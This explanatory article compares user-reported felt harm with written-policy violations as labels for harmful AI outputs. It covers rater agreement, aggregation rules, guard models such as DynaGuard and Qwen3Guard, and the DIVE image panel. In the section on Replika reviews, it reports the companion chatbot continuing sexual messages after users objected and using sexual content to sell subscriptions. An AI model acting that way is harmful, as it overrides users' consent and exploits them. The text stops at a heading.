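# User-reported discomfort and written policy rules as labels for harmful AI outputs

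## What do the two kinds of harm label claim?

Developers and researchers test the safety of an AI system by collecting its outputs and labeling the harmful ones. These labels can be of two kinds. A felt-harm label describes a person, recording their own report of being upset, offended or hurt by an output. A policy label compares the output with a written rule, such as a company's ban on instructions for making weapons, and records whether the output breaks it. Although the two labels record different things, a table of results may list both under the heading "harmful".

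In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that her father died of a stroke three weeks ago and that she waited two hours before calling an ambulance. She asks whether he would have lived if she had called at once. The chatbot replies that he might well have, because early treatment improves the odds, and suggests that she turn to the paperwork.

Three people judge this reply. The woman is the affected user, meaning the person who received the output in real use or, in other cases, the person it is about. A third-party rater is someone researchers recruit to judge outputs meant for other people. A policy rater is trained to apply written rules and set personal reactions aside. Together they supply four labels, because the third-party rater answers two questions.

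| Whose judgement | Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected user | Did this reply hurt you? | Yes, badly |
| Third-party rater, own reaction | How harmful do you find this? | Slightly: tactless, but accurate |
| Third-party rater, guess about others | How harmful would others find this? | Very |
| Policy rater | Does this reply break a rule? | No: it contains no insult, no encouragement of self-harm and no false medical claim |

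All four answers can be correct at once, and each depends on different facts. The woman's answer is wrong only if she misreports her own feelings. The guess about others is a prediction that a survey could refute. The policy rater's verdict depends on the text of the policy. Adding a rule that replies to bereaved people must not assign blame would make the same reply a violation without changing how the woman feels.

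The third-party rater's own reaction is harder to classify. It counts as a felt-harm label because it is a first-person report, but it doesn't measure the reply's effect on the woman. Raters are also usually asked how harmful they find the reply, and someone can find a reply very harmful without being upset by it, so the answers probably mix feeling with opinion.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) paid 637 people from an online panel to answer both of the third-party rater's questions about 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Scores for "harm to self" (how harmful the rater finds the image) were lower on average than scores for "harm to others" (how harmful the rater thinks other people would find it), and raters chose "Not at all harmful" far more often when answering for themselves. Policy raters had already judged the same images, so the dataset holds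 three of the four judgements. It lacks the affected user's judgement because participants in a public challenge had submitted the images as examples of unsafe output, and nobody had met them in ordinary use. Most datasets described as subjective also lack this judgement, since they record the reactions of paid outsiders.

Research on emotion has tested more directly than research on AI harm how well an outsider can stand in for the person concerned. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts and then had six outsiders label each post. Agreement between the outsiders' majority view and the users' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, found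 that models trained on outsiders' labels could not predict how agitated or calm speakers said they felt. The models predicted how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was moderately well, and did much better when the content mattered personally to the speaker, so an outsider's judgement might be more accurate in a case of bereavement.

Both studies concern the feelings of people who wrote or spoke, and a person reading a machine's reply is in a different position. Li and colleagues consider outsiders suitable judges of toxicity, for which a range of perceptions is useful. That is reasonable if toxicity means how people in general perceive a text, but outsiders' judgments give little help to someone who wants to know whether this woman was hurt.

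None of the four labels directly measures later damage to health, money or relationships. The woman might be hurt and recover by evening, or she might sleep badly for months and fall out with her sister over who should have called. Only following her up would show which happened. Philosophers also distinguish being offended from being harmed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which leave out severity. The paper warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to real outcomes. In its own demonstration, on US teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, it multiplies failure rates by estimates of usage and of how common each problem is, and presents the result as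 possible exposure, not observed clinical harm.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

What a label means depends largely on the instruction the rater received. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) names two kinds of instruction for labelling language data. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own view, while in prescriptive annotation they must apply a single view set out in the guidelines.

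To label Twitter posts, they asked descriptive raters "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told them to ignore what other people might think. They asked prescriptive raters "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", gave them a link to the criteria, and told them to ignore their own feelings. A guess about how others would react therefore fits neither set of instructions.

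Descriptive annotation works like a detailed survey. It shows which items divide people and which ones nearly everybody condemns. Developers can train a model on the full range of answers or model different raters separately, and they can estimate how acceptable a system's decisions would be to its users. As with a survey, someone has to decide whom the data should represent and then recruit dozens or hundreds of those people for every item. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters but covered only 15 texts. When two raters disagree, there is no reference answer to show whether they hold different beliefs or one of them misread the post. Standard training methods also require a single label for each item, which discards the variation among raters.

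Prescriptive annotation suits an organisation that needs one specified behaviour, such as a social media company enforcing its content policy. Disagreement between raters then suggests that one of them misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and either problem can be fixed. Because the chosen view is written down, outsiders can also read and object to it.

Writing guidelines is hard, however. No guideline settles every case, and whoever chooses the view to encode may leave out marginalised people. Raters also need training and time to apply the guidelines, which can be long. Those for Facebook's moderators, shared by a whistleblower in 2021, ran to 300 pages. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines sharply increased agreement between raters, but the researchers expect raters to keep using their own judgement wherever guidelines have gaps.

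Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that follow neither paradigm, though they do not rank the two. They examined eleven English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and two did not clearly follow either. One of these gave raters eleven specific criteria for hate speech, but the criteria included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and each rater had to decide what that meant. Labels made this way do not encode a consistent standard, and they are not a survey of opinion either, because the raters believed they were applying a definition.

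Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, found that this fault was widespread. Most of the datasets they examined were meant to train classifiers, which need consistent labels, yet many used definitions loose enough to let in personal judgement. They advise dataset builders to decide on the purpose first and then state where raters may differ. They concede that some disagreement will remain, since even courts struggle to interpret hate speech law consistently.

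Policy labels come from prescriptive annotation. Felt-harm labels need descriptive annotation, but descriptive annotation doesn't always measure felt harm, because a rater can sincerely call a post hateful without having been hurt by it. A label can also concern users' feelings and still be a policy label. In an October 2025 addendum on its GPT-5 model, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, in which an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) checked whether the outputs broke OpenAI's policies.

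### What people use the labels for

The most visible use of policy labels is to score a system. OpenAI's system card (a published account of a model's testing) for a preview of GPT-5.6 reports a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that the model produced nothing the relevant policy disallows. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also tests how its models handle requests in areas its Usage Policy covers, alongside user wellbeing and bias.

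Readers of such a score need to know whose judgement it reflects. Yu and colleagues recommend stating, for every benchmark, whose values define harm, whether those of experts, a policy or the affected communities. Only 38% of the benchmarks in their review had definitions or measures tied to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

Developers also use labels to train guard models, which classify prompts or outputs as allowed or disallowed under a policy. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes two tasks for a guard model, judging whether a user's request is unsafe and whether a reply is unsafe given the request. Providers run guard models to enforce their policies while a chatbot is in use, and researchers use them for scoring. Developers usually show the model many labelled examples until it applies the same labels to new text, so its verdicts mean whatever the original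 labels meant.

Some newer guard models take the rule as an input. With *Shieldstral* (2026), the operator writes the criterion in ordinary language when running the model, partly because public safety datasets sort harms into incompatible categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of an image that strict rules would flag but a policy allowing sexual content would not. Because the label depends on the policy as well as the image, it is incomplete unless the policy comes with it.

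A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs, and its scores guide the training of another model. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The choice of label therefore affects how the chatbot behaves. In the invented case, judgements from people like the bereaved woman would push it away from blunt answers about blame, while the policy rater's judgements would not, because that rater found nothing wrong.

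### Agreement, aggregation and validity

Dataset builders usually have several people label the same items and report inter-rater agreement, meaning how often they give the same label. Plain percentages can mislead. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of data in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. The usual correction is

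κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies. Both call 4 harmful and 88 harmless. They disagree on the other 8, and each rater calls 4 of those harmful. They agree on 92% of the replies. But each rater called 8 replies harmful and 92 harmless, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 85%. Correcting for chance gives a score of 0.46. This is a fairer measure than 92%, because the raters agreed on only 4 of the 12 replies that at least one of them called harmful. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, and can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

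An aggregation rule combines several raters' answers into one label, and the choice of rule can change the label. Suppose five third-party raters score the reply to the bereaved woman for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers count 3 or above as harmful. If the scores are 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, the reply is harmless by majority vote but harmful by the average, which is 3.2.

Rastogi and colleagues combine ratings in more than one way. In their simulations, they average five raters' scores. To compare their raters with policy raters, they take the higher of each person's harm-to-self and harm-to-others scores, then use the most common value across people. The resulting label does not show whether raters found the image harmful themselves or only expected that others would.

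A label is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, which is separate from whether it is scored consistently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same distinction. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may agree because they share a prejudice, and both be wrong.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) shows how much people's labels for their own emotions can differ from outsiders' labels. In its experiment, 179 Dutch speakers chatted with what they were told was an automated customer-service agent, but a student typed the replies. Participants then labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. The outsiders agreed with one another fairly well, with an alpha of 0.61, but their average agreement with the participants was 0.21.

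A likely reason is that outsiders rely on wording. They all mark a "thank you" as gratitude, whether or not the writer felt any. The gap may overstate the problem, since the participants were acting out set scenarios and had no training in the emotion categories. The labels also concern emotions in users' messages, not harm from a reply. But a researcher who saw only the 0.61 would not have known about the gap.

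*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient" for validity. This holds for policy labels even when reliability means agreement between raters, because raters who apply the same rule to the same text should reach the same answer. Felt-harm labels can be valid without agreement between people, because the same reply can hurt one person and not another, and both reports would be accurate. Agreement between affected users often can't be computed anyway, since only one person received the reply. A better check on a felt-harm label is whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again.

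Some common practice does not account for this difference. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), safety benchmarks often set a minimum level of agreement and exclude borderline cases below it. This removes cases where the rule is unclear when the labels come from a policy, but with felt-harm labels it removes outputs that hurt some people and not others. The remaining felt-harm data show high agreement because they cover only harms that everyone reacts to in the same way. The reply to the bereaved woman, with its scores of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, would probably be among the first excluded.

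## How is each label produced in practice?

Developers and researchers collect labels of user-reported discomfort by waiting for users to complain or by asking them. Policy labels take longer to set up because someone has to write the policy and then train raters or a guard model to apply it.

### Collecting felt reports

The cheapest method is a thumbs-down button under each reply. The affected user can respond while reading, and each press is linked to a specific reply, but it doesn't show whether the reply caused harm. If the bereaved woman presses the button, the developer cannot tell whether the reply hurt her, seemed wrong or ran too long. If she closes the app instead, she looks the same in the data as a satisfied user. Some people also press the button to steer the chatbot, which is possible because developers train models on these ratings.

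To report an output, users have to give a reason, usually from a list that might include harassment, self-harm and illegal content. This encourages them to describe what happened as a broken rule, and they may not report being hurt by something that fits none of the reasons. Filling in a form also takes effort, so users probably don't report an output if they are only mildly upset or expect the company to ignore them.

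Platforms often turn these reports into policy labels. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, describes how platforms pass user reports to trained raters, who decide whether each item breaks a policy. Raters also handle appeals from people who think the platform wrongly flagged their content. The paper gives "noisy user reports" as an example of a queue in which most items break no rule. "Noisy" is a fair description when the goal is enforcement, but someone who reports a permitted comment may still be upset by it. A platform that stores only the rater's verdict loses that information.

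An app store review consists of a star rating and a comment on the whole product. People with strong opinions are probably the most likely to write one, and users who uninstall the app without commenting don't appear in the data. Reviewers rarely include the conversation they are complaining about, so researchers can usually label the review but not the output.

A survey of recent experience samples users whether or not they have complained. Instagram, for example, has asked its users about bad experiences in the previous week. Unlike a count of complaints, such a survey can estimate what share of users were upset, although it misses people who ignore the invitation or have already left. The wording also affects the answers. "Has the chatbot upset you in the past week?" is a leading question and leaves each person to decide what counts as upset. Asking first what happened and then how it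 felt separates the event from the reaction. Both versions rely on memory, and neither identifies the output unless the respondent can retrieve it.

Researchers can also pay third-party raters to report their own reactions. Each rater responds to every assigned item, so the missing reactions are those of people who never sign up for such work or who quit because the material distresses them. Researchers usually ask how harmful raters find an output, which elicits opinions as much as feelings.

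Some studies exclude the only rater who resembles an affected user, the person who wrote the prompt. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had participants rate the harmfulness of models' replies, but discarded each person's ratings of replies to their own prompts to avoid bias. This makes sense for comparing models, since someone who tried to provoke a harmful reply may want to have succeeded. The remaining ratings all came from third parties, who agreed closely (alpha = 0.799). They disagreed most often over whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer.

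### Harassment complaints in Replika reviews

Replika is a companion chatbot that its maker, Luka, markets as a caring friend. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi searched 154,315 English-language reviews of the app for complaints of sexual harassment. The reviews were posted on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. The reviewers were affected users describing their own experience, which is rare in research on AI harm.

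The researchers first removed 51,730 reviews that were very short or longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the short ones lacked context and the long ones would have raised processing costs. Software that detects the tone of a text then picked out 35,105 negative reviews. Two annotators read 500 of these and marked the ones that fitted a written definition of online sexual harassment, agreeing almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.994). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model applied the same definition to all 35,105 and flagged 1,040. The annotators checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, which left 800.

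For these 800 labels, reviewers reported their feelings, and annotators used prescriptive annotation to select which reports to include. The definition also refers to feelings, since it covers unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person "feel offended, humiliated or intimidated". The two annotators did not see the conversations and could not judge the chatbot's messages directly, so the kappa of 0.994 measures their agreement about what the reviews said.

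The researchers then sorted the complaints by what the users described. One review could fall into several groups.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety measures that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
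| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Many of the people who reported failed safety measures had already downvoted or reported messages in the app, or told the chatbot to stop, and said that it carried on. Others had set the relationship to "friend", or had paid for a "brother" or "mentor" setting, and still received sexual messages. Some users who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained that the chatbot went further than they wanted. A policy that simply allowed or banned sexual content would miss this last complaint, because it depends on what the user had agreed to.

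Users reported discomfort, disgust and disappointment, and a few described panic attacks or sleepless nights. In 111 reviews, users raised concerns about privacy or children using the app, and 21 reviewers said they were minors.

The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of all the reviews. This share doesn't measure how often Replika harassed its users, because most users never write a review and the study has no count of conversations. Even among the reviews, 0.5% is a minimum. Apart from the 500 test reviews, nobody checked the roughly 34,000 that GPT-3.5 did not flag. The length limit may also have removed the most detailed accounts, and the tone filter could drop a review that praised the app and mentioned the flirting in passing.

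Changes over time are more informative. Complaints peaked in December 2022, by the study's timeline, at 2.97% of that month's reviews. Replika's avatars had begun sending selfies around September, and male avatars began sending erotic ones in December. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Luka from using Italian users' data, and Luka restricted erotic role-play. Complaints then fell. The press began covering the story just after the peak, so news coverage probably did not cause the rise, though it may have affected later reviews.

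Namvarpour and colleagues also note that the reviews carry no information about age, gender or culture, so they could not compare how different groups reacted. They add that the reviews are too short to show lasting effects and probably over-represent complaints. They suggest diary studies to learn more about individual users.

### From a list of hazards to a label

Producing a policy label starts with a list of hazards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on the guard models made by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives eight categories for outputs: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods and copyright violation. Raters can flag only what is on the list, and none of these categories clearly covers the reply to the bereaved woman.

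Each category then needs a definition, and most definitions need exceptions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted the words in four social media policies. Bluesky's had 3,014 words, of which only 242 described the labels. Meta's had 26,298, about four-fifths of them detailing enforcement. Thomas and colleagues rewrote Google's public policies as numbered clauses so that a language model could apply them. The election rules became eight clauses, one of which bars comments that mislead voters about when or where to vote.

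Raters have to learn the policy and try it on real cases before the main work starts. Majumdar and colleagues did this for 4,000 Bluesky posts written by people, not AI systems. The researchers labelled the posts themselves, using Bluesky's published definitions, without professional moderators to consult. Two of them independently labelled 100 posts as a pilot. They then reviewed every disagreement and wrote decision rules for the difficult cases, such as artistic nudity, figurative talk of violence and political criticism.

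The researchers kept revising the rules after the main labelling began. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the two labellers disagreed on 31. They settled 21 by discussion, which led to changes in the rules, and a third researcher decided the other 10. In later batches, the third researcher decided every dispute. Agreement before these decisions was high, with a kappa of 0.813. Most of the disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts.

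Someone also needs to check the finished labels. Thomas and colleagues had researchers use the published policy text to relabel 500 comments that Google's raters had already judged. The researchers agreed with 90% to 98% of the raters' decisions that a comment broke a given policy, but with only 77% of the decisions that a comment broke none. For most of the remaining 23%, the researchers could not decide because they saw only the comment, while the raters could also see the page and the surrounding conversation. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" could be a threat of violence or a remark about a video game. Raters of chatbot replies face the same difficulty when they see one message without the rest of the conversation.

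The way researchers resolve disagreements between raters can considerably change the share of outputs labeled harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, raters disagreed about 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and responses. Of the pairs they agreed on, they labeled 17.5% harmful. A fifth rater then judged the disputed pairs and labeled 57 of them harmful, which brought the rate across all 525 pairs to 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if every disputed pair had been counted as safe, and 40% if every one had been counted as harmful.

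Language models now do some of the labelling. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three models labelled each item, and the researchers accepted the models' label only when all three agreed on both the verdict and the category. Disputed items went to human annotators, who were given strict definitions and standard examples. In a pilot at Google, Thomas and colleagues instead had a model highlight relevant passages for the raters. The raters' precision (the share of flagged items that were real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that they flagged) both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The researchers warn that such help could also bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

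### One rule and a borderline reply

Majumdar and colleagues assembled a version of Bluesky's rule for labeling rude content from the platform's public documents. Their version covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", with two exceptions. It allows harsh content that offers substantive criticism without an intent to attack. It also allows crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement without attacking a person or group, such as swearing at an object or a situation.

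Suppose a chatbot's operator adopts this rule, and a man asks the chatbot for a blunt opinion of his job application letter. The chatbot replies that the letter is a bloody mess, names the wrong company in its first line and never mentions his experience. A policy rater has to consider the rule because the language is crude. But it describes a letter, and the reply identifies two faults that the man can fix, so both exceptions apply and the rater records no violation.

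If the reply ends with "Only someone lazy would send this," the exception for objects no longer applies, because that sentence is about the man. The exception for criticism depends on whether the author intended to attack, a test written for human authors that is hard to apply to a chatbot. Raters might disagree about whether the remark is an insult or the bluntness the man requested.

The operator could settle this by adding a decision rule, such as one that counts any insult to the user's character as an attack even when the user has asked for blunt feedback. Both raters would then record a violation. The man's feelings don't affect either verdict, though even the permitted version may have hurt him if he spent a week on the letter.

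### Guard models that take the policy as input

An operator whose policy differs from a guard model's fixed list of hazards has to retrain the model or accept the mismatch. Models that take the policy as an input, like *Shieldstral*, avoid this. Standard hazard lists do not include refunds, for example, but Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) use this case in *DynaGuard* to explain the need for models that take the policy as an input.

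The training data for the DynaGuard model started with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, and ambiguous ones were removed. The remaining rules were combined into 40,000 policies, and language models wrote a conversation for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced the training labels by checking each conversation against one rule at a time. A breach of any rule made the whole conversation a violation. Human annotators reviewed 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

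The test set has 543 conversations, which the researchers planned by hand around rules that do not appear in the training data. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, or 100 when the result is given as a percentage.

| Model | F1 on custom policies | Average F1 on six standard safety tests |
|---|---|---|
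| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (general model) | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| WildGuard (fixed categories) | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 (built around fixed categories) | 13.1 | 72.1 |

WildGuard nearly matched DynaGuard on standard hazards but failed on custom rules. Many of those rules, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day limit on returns, have little to do with harm. A "violation" from a model like DynaGuard is therefore a policy label, and readers need to check the policy to tell whether it is also a label for harm.

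Hoover and colleagues tried to keep ambiguous cases out of the test, so annotators who reviewed 25 of its conversations agreed with one another every time. Real use is likely to be more ambiguous. The reply about the job application letter would be a poor fit for such a test.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model relies on the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rule each text had broken, so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its answer in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard seems to apply some fixed standard for what is unacceptable, whatever the operator's policy permits.

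More recent systems report better results on their own tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model on policies held out from training, compared with 88.8 for a much larger general model. Its test differs from DynaGuard's, so the scores are not comparable. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) keeps a default list of 28 risk categories and trains its model on examples in which the rules change, so that an operator can add or redefine a category without retraining.

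### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard handles differences between policies by adding a third label, controversial, to safe and unsafe. The label covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy. Operators treat controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The "controversial" label records disagreement between models, not between people. Several Qwen models voted on the initial safe and unsafe labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The team then split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a larger share of safe examples and the other with a larger share of unsafe ones. Each pair classified the half it had not seen, and the team labeled an item controversial when the two models classified it differently. The reply to the bereaved woman, on which the invented raters disagreed, would receive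 the label only if the two models also disagreed on it.

On tests of users' prompts, the better mode depends on who built the test. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis dataset, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The choice of mode matters less for outputs, where the two scores were within 2 points of each other on six of the seven English tests.

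The team reports an average of 90.0 on English prompts, using the better mode for each test. To match that, an operator would have to know in advance which mode suits the policy. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier guard model.

### Written instructions or labelled examples

An operator can also show a model past decisions in place of detailed rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on their set of Bluesky posts, using general-purpose models that process text and images. The models received label definitions in both conditions. In one, they also received Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules. In the other, they received, for each label, ten posts that Bluesky had already moderated, along with ten safe posts.

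On the random sample, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Everything it flagged was unsafe, but it found only about one in eight unsafe posts. Detailed rules were especially useful because they reduced false alarms. Models given only the label definitions flagged far more posts than the human labellers did, and adding the rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged.

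Examples cost much more than instructions because the model has to process all the sample posts, including their images, for every decision. With Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, labelling the posts with examples cost roughly three times as much. Instructions are also easier to update for an operator whose policy changes often, because someone can edit a sentence without collecting new cases.

Only 27 of the 1,000 posts in the random sample were unsafe, so a gap of 0.01 in F1 is meaningless. The comparison may also be unfair to examples, because they carried Bluesky's decisions as labels while scoring used the researchers' own labels as the correct answers. The two sometimes disagreed: the researchers judged only 83.7% of the moderated posts they reviewed to be unsafe.

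Guard models did worse than general models on this task. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Shieldstral found 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged about a third of the whole sample, for an F1 of 0.13. Their makers designed both guard models to check conversations with AI systems. The results show that they transfer badly to social media, but are weaker evidence of how well they judge a chatbot's replies.

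Written exceptions did not remove disagreement either. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision and agreed with each other in only 40% of these cases.

### How far the policies differ

Guard models and safety datasets encode policies that vary widely. *PolicyMem* (2026) lists five common datasets with between 11 and 20 categories of harm each. Some datasets label a prompt alone, and others label a prompt together with its reply. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), one dataset may record whether an attack made a model comply, while another records whether the text breaks a content rule. *CourtGuard* re-examined samples under a single policy and had to reverse some of the labels, but it stresses that a reversed label was not necessarily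 wrong under the original policy.

Anyone who combines datasets runs into these conflicts. YuFeng-XGuard relabelled its sources under one standard and found items whose labels changed between safe and unsafe. It filtered out some of these items, about 10% of the data. This made the training labels more consistent, but it also removed cases where policies differ, which a model that has to follow many policies could learn from.

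The conflicts also affect comparisons between guard models. WildGuard scores 89.4 on Aegis prompts and 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the Qwen team found it too restrictive. Part of that gap comes from a difference in policy, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean WildGuard made more mistakes by its own standard.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three guard models on the same responses. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of them, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. These rates are fairly close, but the models often flagged different responses. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the other two, and more about explosives and chemical weapons. A developer who replaced one of these models with another could therefore report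 a similar harm rate but count different harms.

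## How often do felt harm and policy violations coincide?

An output can upset someone and break a rule, do only one of these, or do neither.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone felt harmed | A chatbot calls a user a worthless idiot, although its policy bans insults | A stranger comments "Get back to the kitchen" on a 16-year-old girl's post about cars |
| Nobody felt harmed | A chatbot chats happily about fireworks, although its policy restricts talk of regulated goods | An image generator draws an Irish dog on request |

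The insult is invented and the other three examples are real. The girl's father, former Facebook engineering director Arturo Bejar, told Meta's chief executive in an email that the comment had deeply upset her but was far from breaking policy (*Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences*, 2021). Experts labelled the fireworks conversation unsafe in a study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues (*All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, 2023). Nobody asked the user how it felt, but the messages are full of exclamation marks. The dog is one of the harmless images that Rastogi and colleagues used to check that their raters were paying attention.

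The overlap between felt harm and policy violations can mean either the share of felt harms that break a rule or the share of violations that someone felt as harmful. These shares can differ widely. If a policy bans only death threats, nearly every violation will frighten someone, but violations will make up a tiny part of what upsets people.

The studies below that applied both labels to AI outputs used third-party raters, so their "felt harm" is an outsider's opinion. The evidence from affected users comes from social media, where other people wrote most of the upsetting content.

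### Policy raters and a diverse panel on the same images

The most direct comparison comes from DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues' dataset of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They recruited 637 raters in the US and UK from 30 demographic groups, combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each pair received about 32 ratings from these raters, in addition to five earlier ratings from policy raters.

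A majority of the policy raters called 24% of the pairs in DIVE unsafe. This figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs. They drew from a public challenge's pool of more than 5,000 pairs, favoring those on which the submitter and the five policy raters were most evenly split. Pairs that all six people called unsafe made up 44% of the pool but only 5.5% of DIVE. The researchers' counts imply that a majority of policy raters called about 53% of the pool unsafe. The 24% is therefore weak evidence of how often policy raters flag AI images in general.

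Rastogi and colleagues also ran two image guard models on the same pairs. LlavaGuard flagged 34% of the pairs and ShieldGemma flagged 25%, but the models and the policy raters often flagged different pairs.

| Type of harm | Pairs | Policy raters and both models said safe | Policy raters and both models said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
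| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

The diverse panel rated as harmful many of the bias pairs that the policy raters and the models had passed. The policy raters and the models had fewer such misses on explicit images, and the policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violent images. The bias pairs include prompts such as "a group of typical scientists" and "beautiful secretary". The resulting pictures need not be graphic, so a rater has to recognise the stereotype.

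Calling these pairs "missed" assumes that the panel was right. The panel's label uses the higher of each person's harm-to-self and harm-to-others scores, which probably increased the number of misses. The main comparison also covers only pairs that the panel found harmful and the policy raters or models passed, so it leaves out pairs that broke a policy but that the panel did not find harmful.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that existing safety evaluations may miss harms that a diverse panel is more likely to catch. But they cannot tell whether the gap comes from the policy raters' training or their demographics, because they had no record of those raters' age, gender or ethnicity. Different raters applying the same policy might have caught more of the bias pairs.

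The panel members often disagreed with each other, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24. Demographic differences explain a little of this. If a woman and a man of similar background rate images on the same topic, the probability that the woman's score is higher is about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The widest ethnic gap was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57 that the Black rater's score was higher. The figure for the youngest and oldest raters was 0.503. When raters guessed how harmful others would find the image, the gender and ethnic figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

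Small differences like these can still change a verdict, because safety teams often rely on three to five raters. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. All-South Asian, all-Latinx and all-Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs (5% or 6% of the total) that a panel of everyone else would probably have passed. All-White panels passed 17 bias pairs that other panels flagged. Such differences could be errors or real differences of view.

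The small Gemma model that the researchers tested as a judge could not replace the panel. Its image scores had almost no correlation with the raters' scores (0.02). Telling the model which demographic group to imitate raised the correlation to 0.23, and adding sample ratings did not improve it further. Larger models might do better.

### What the panel objected to

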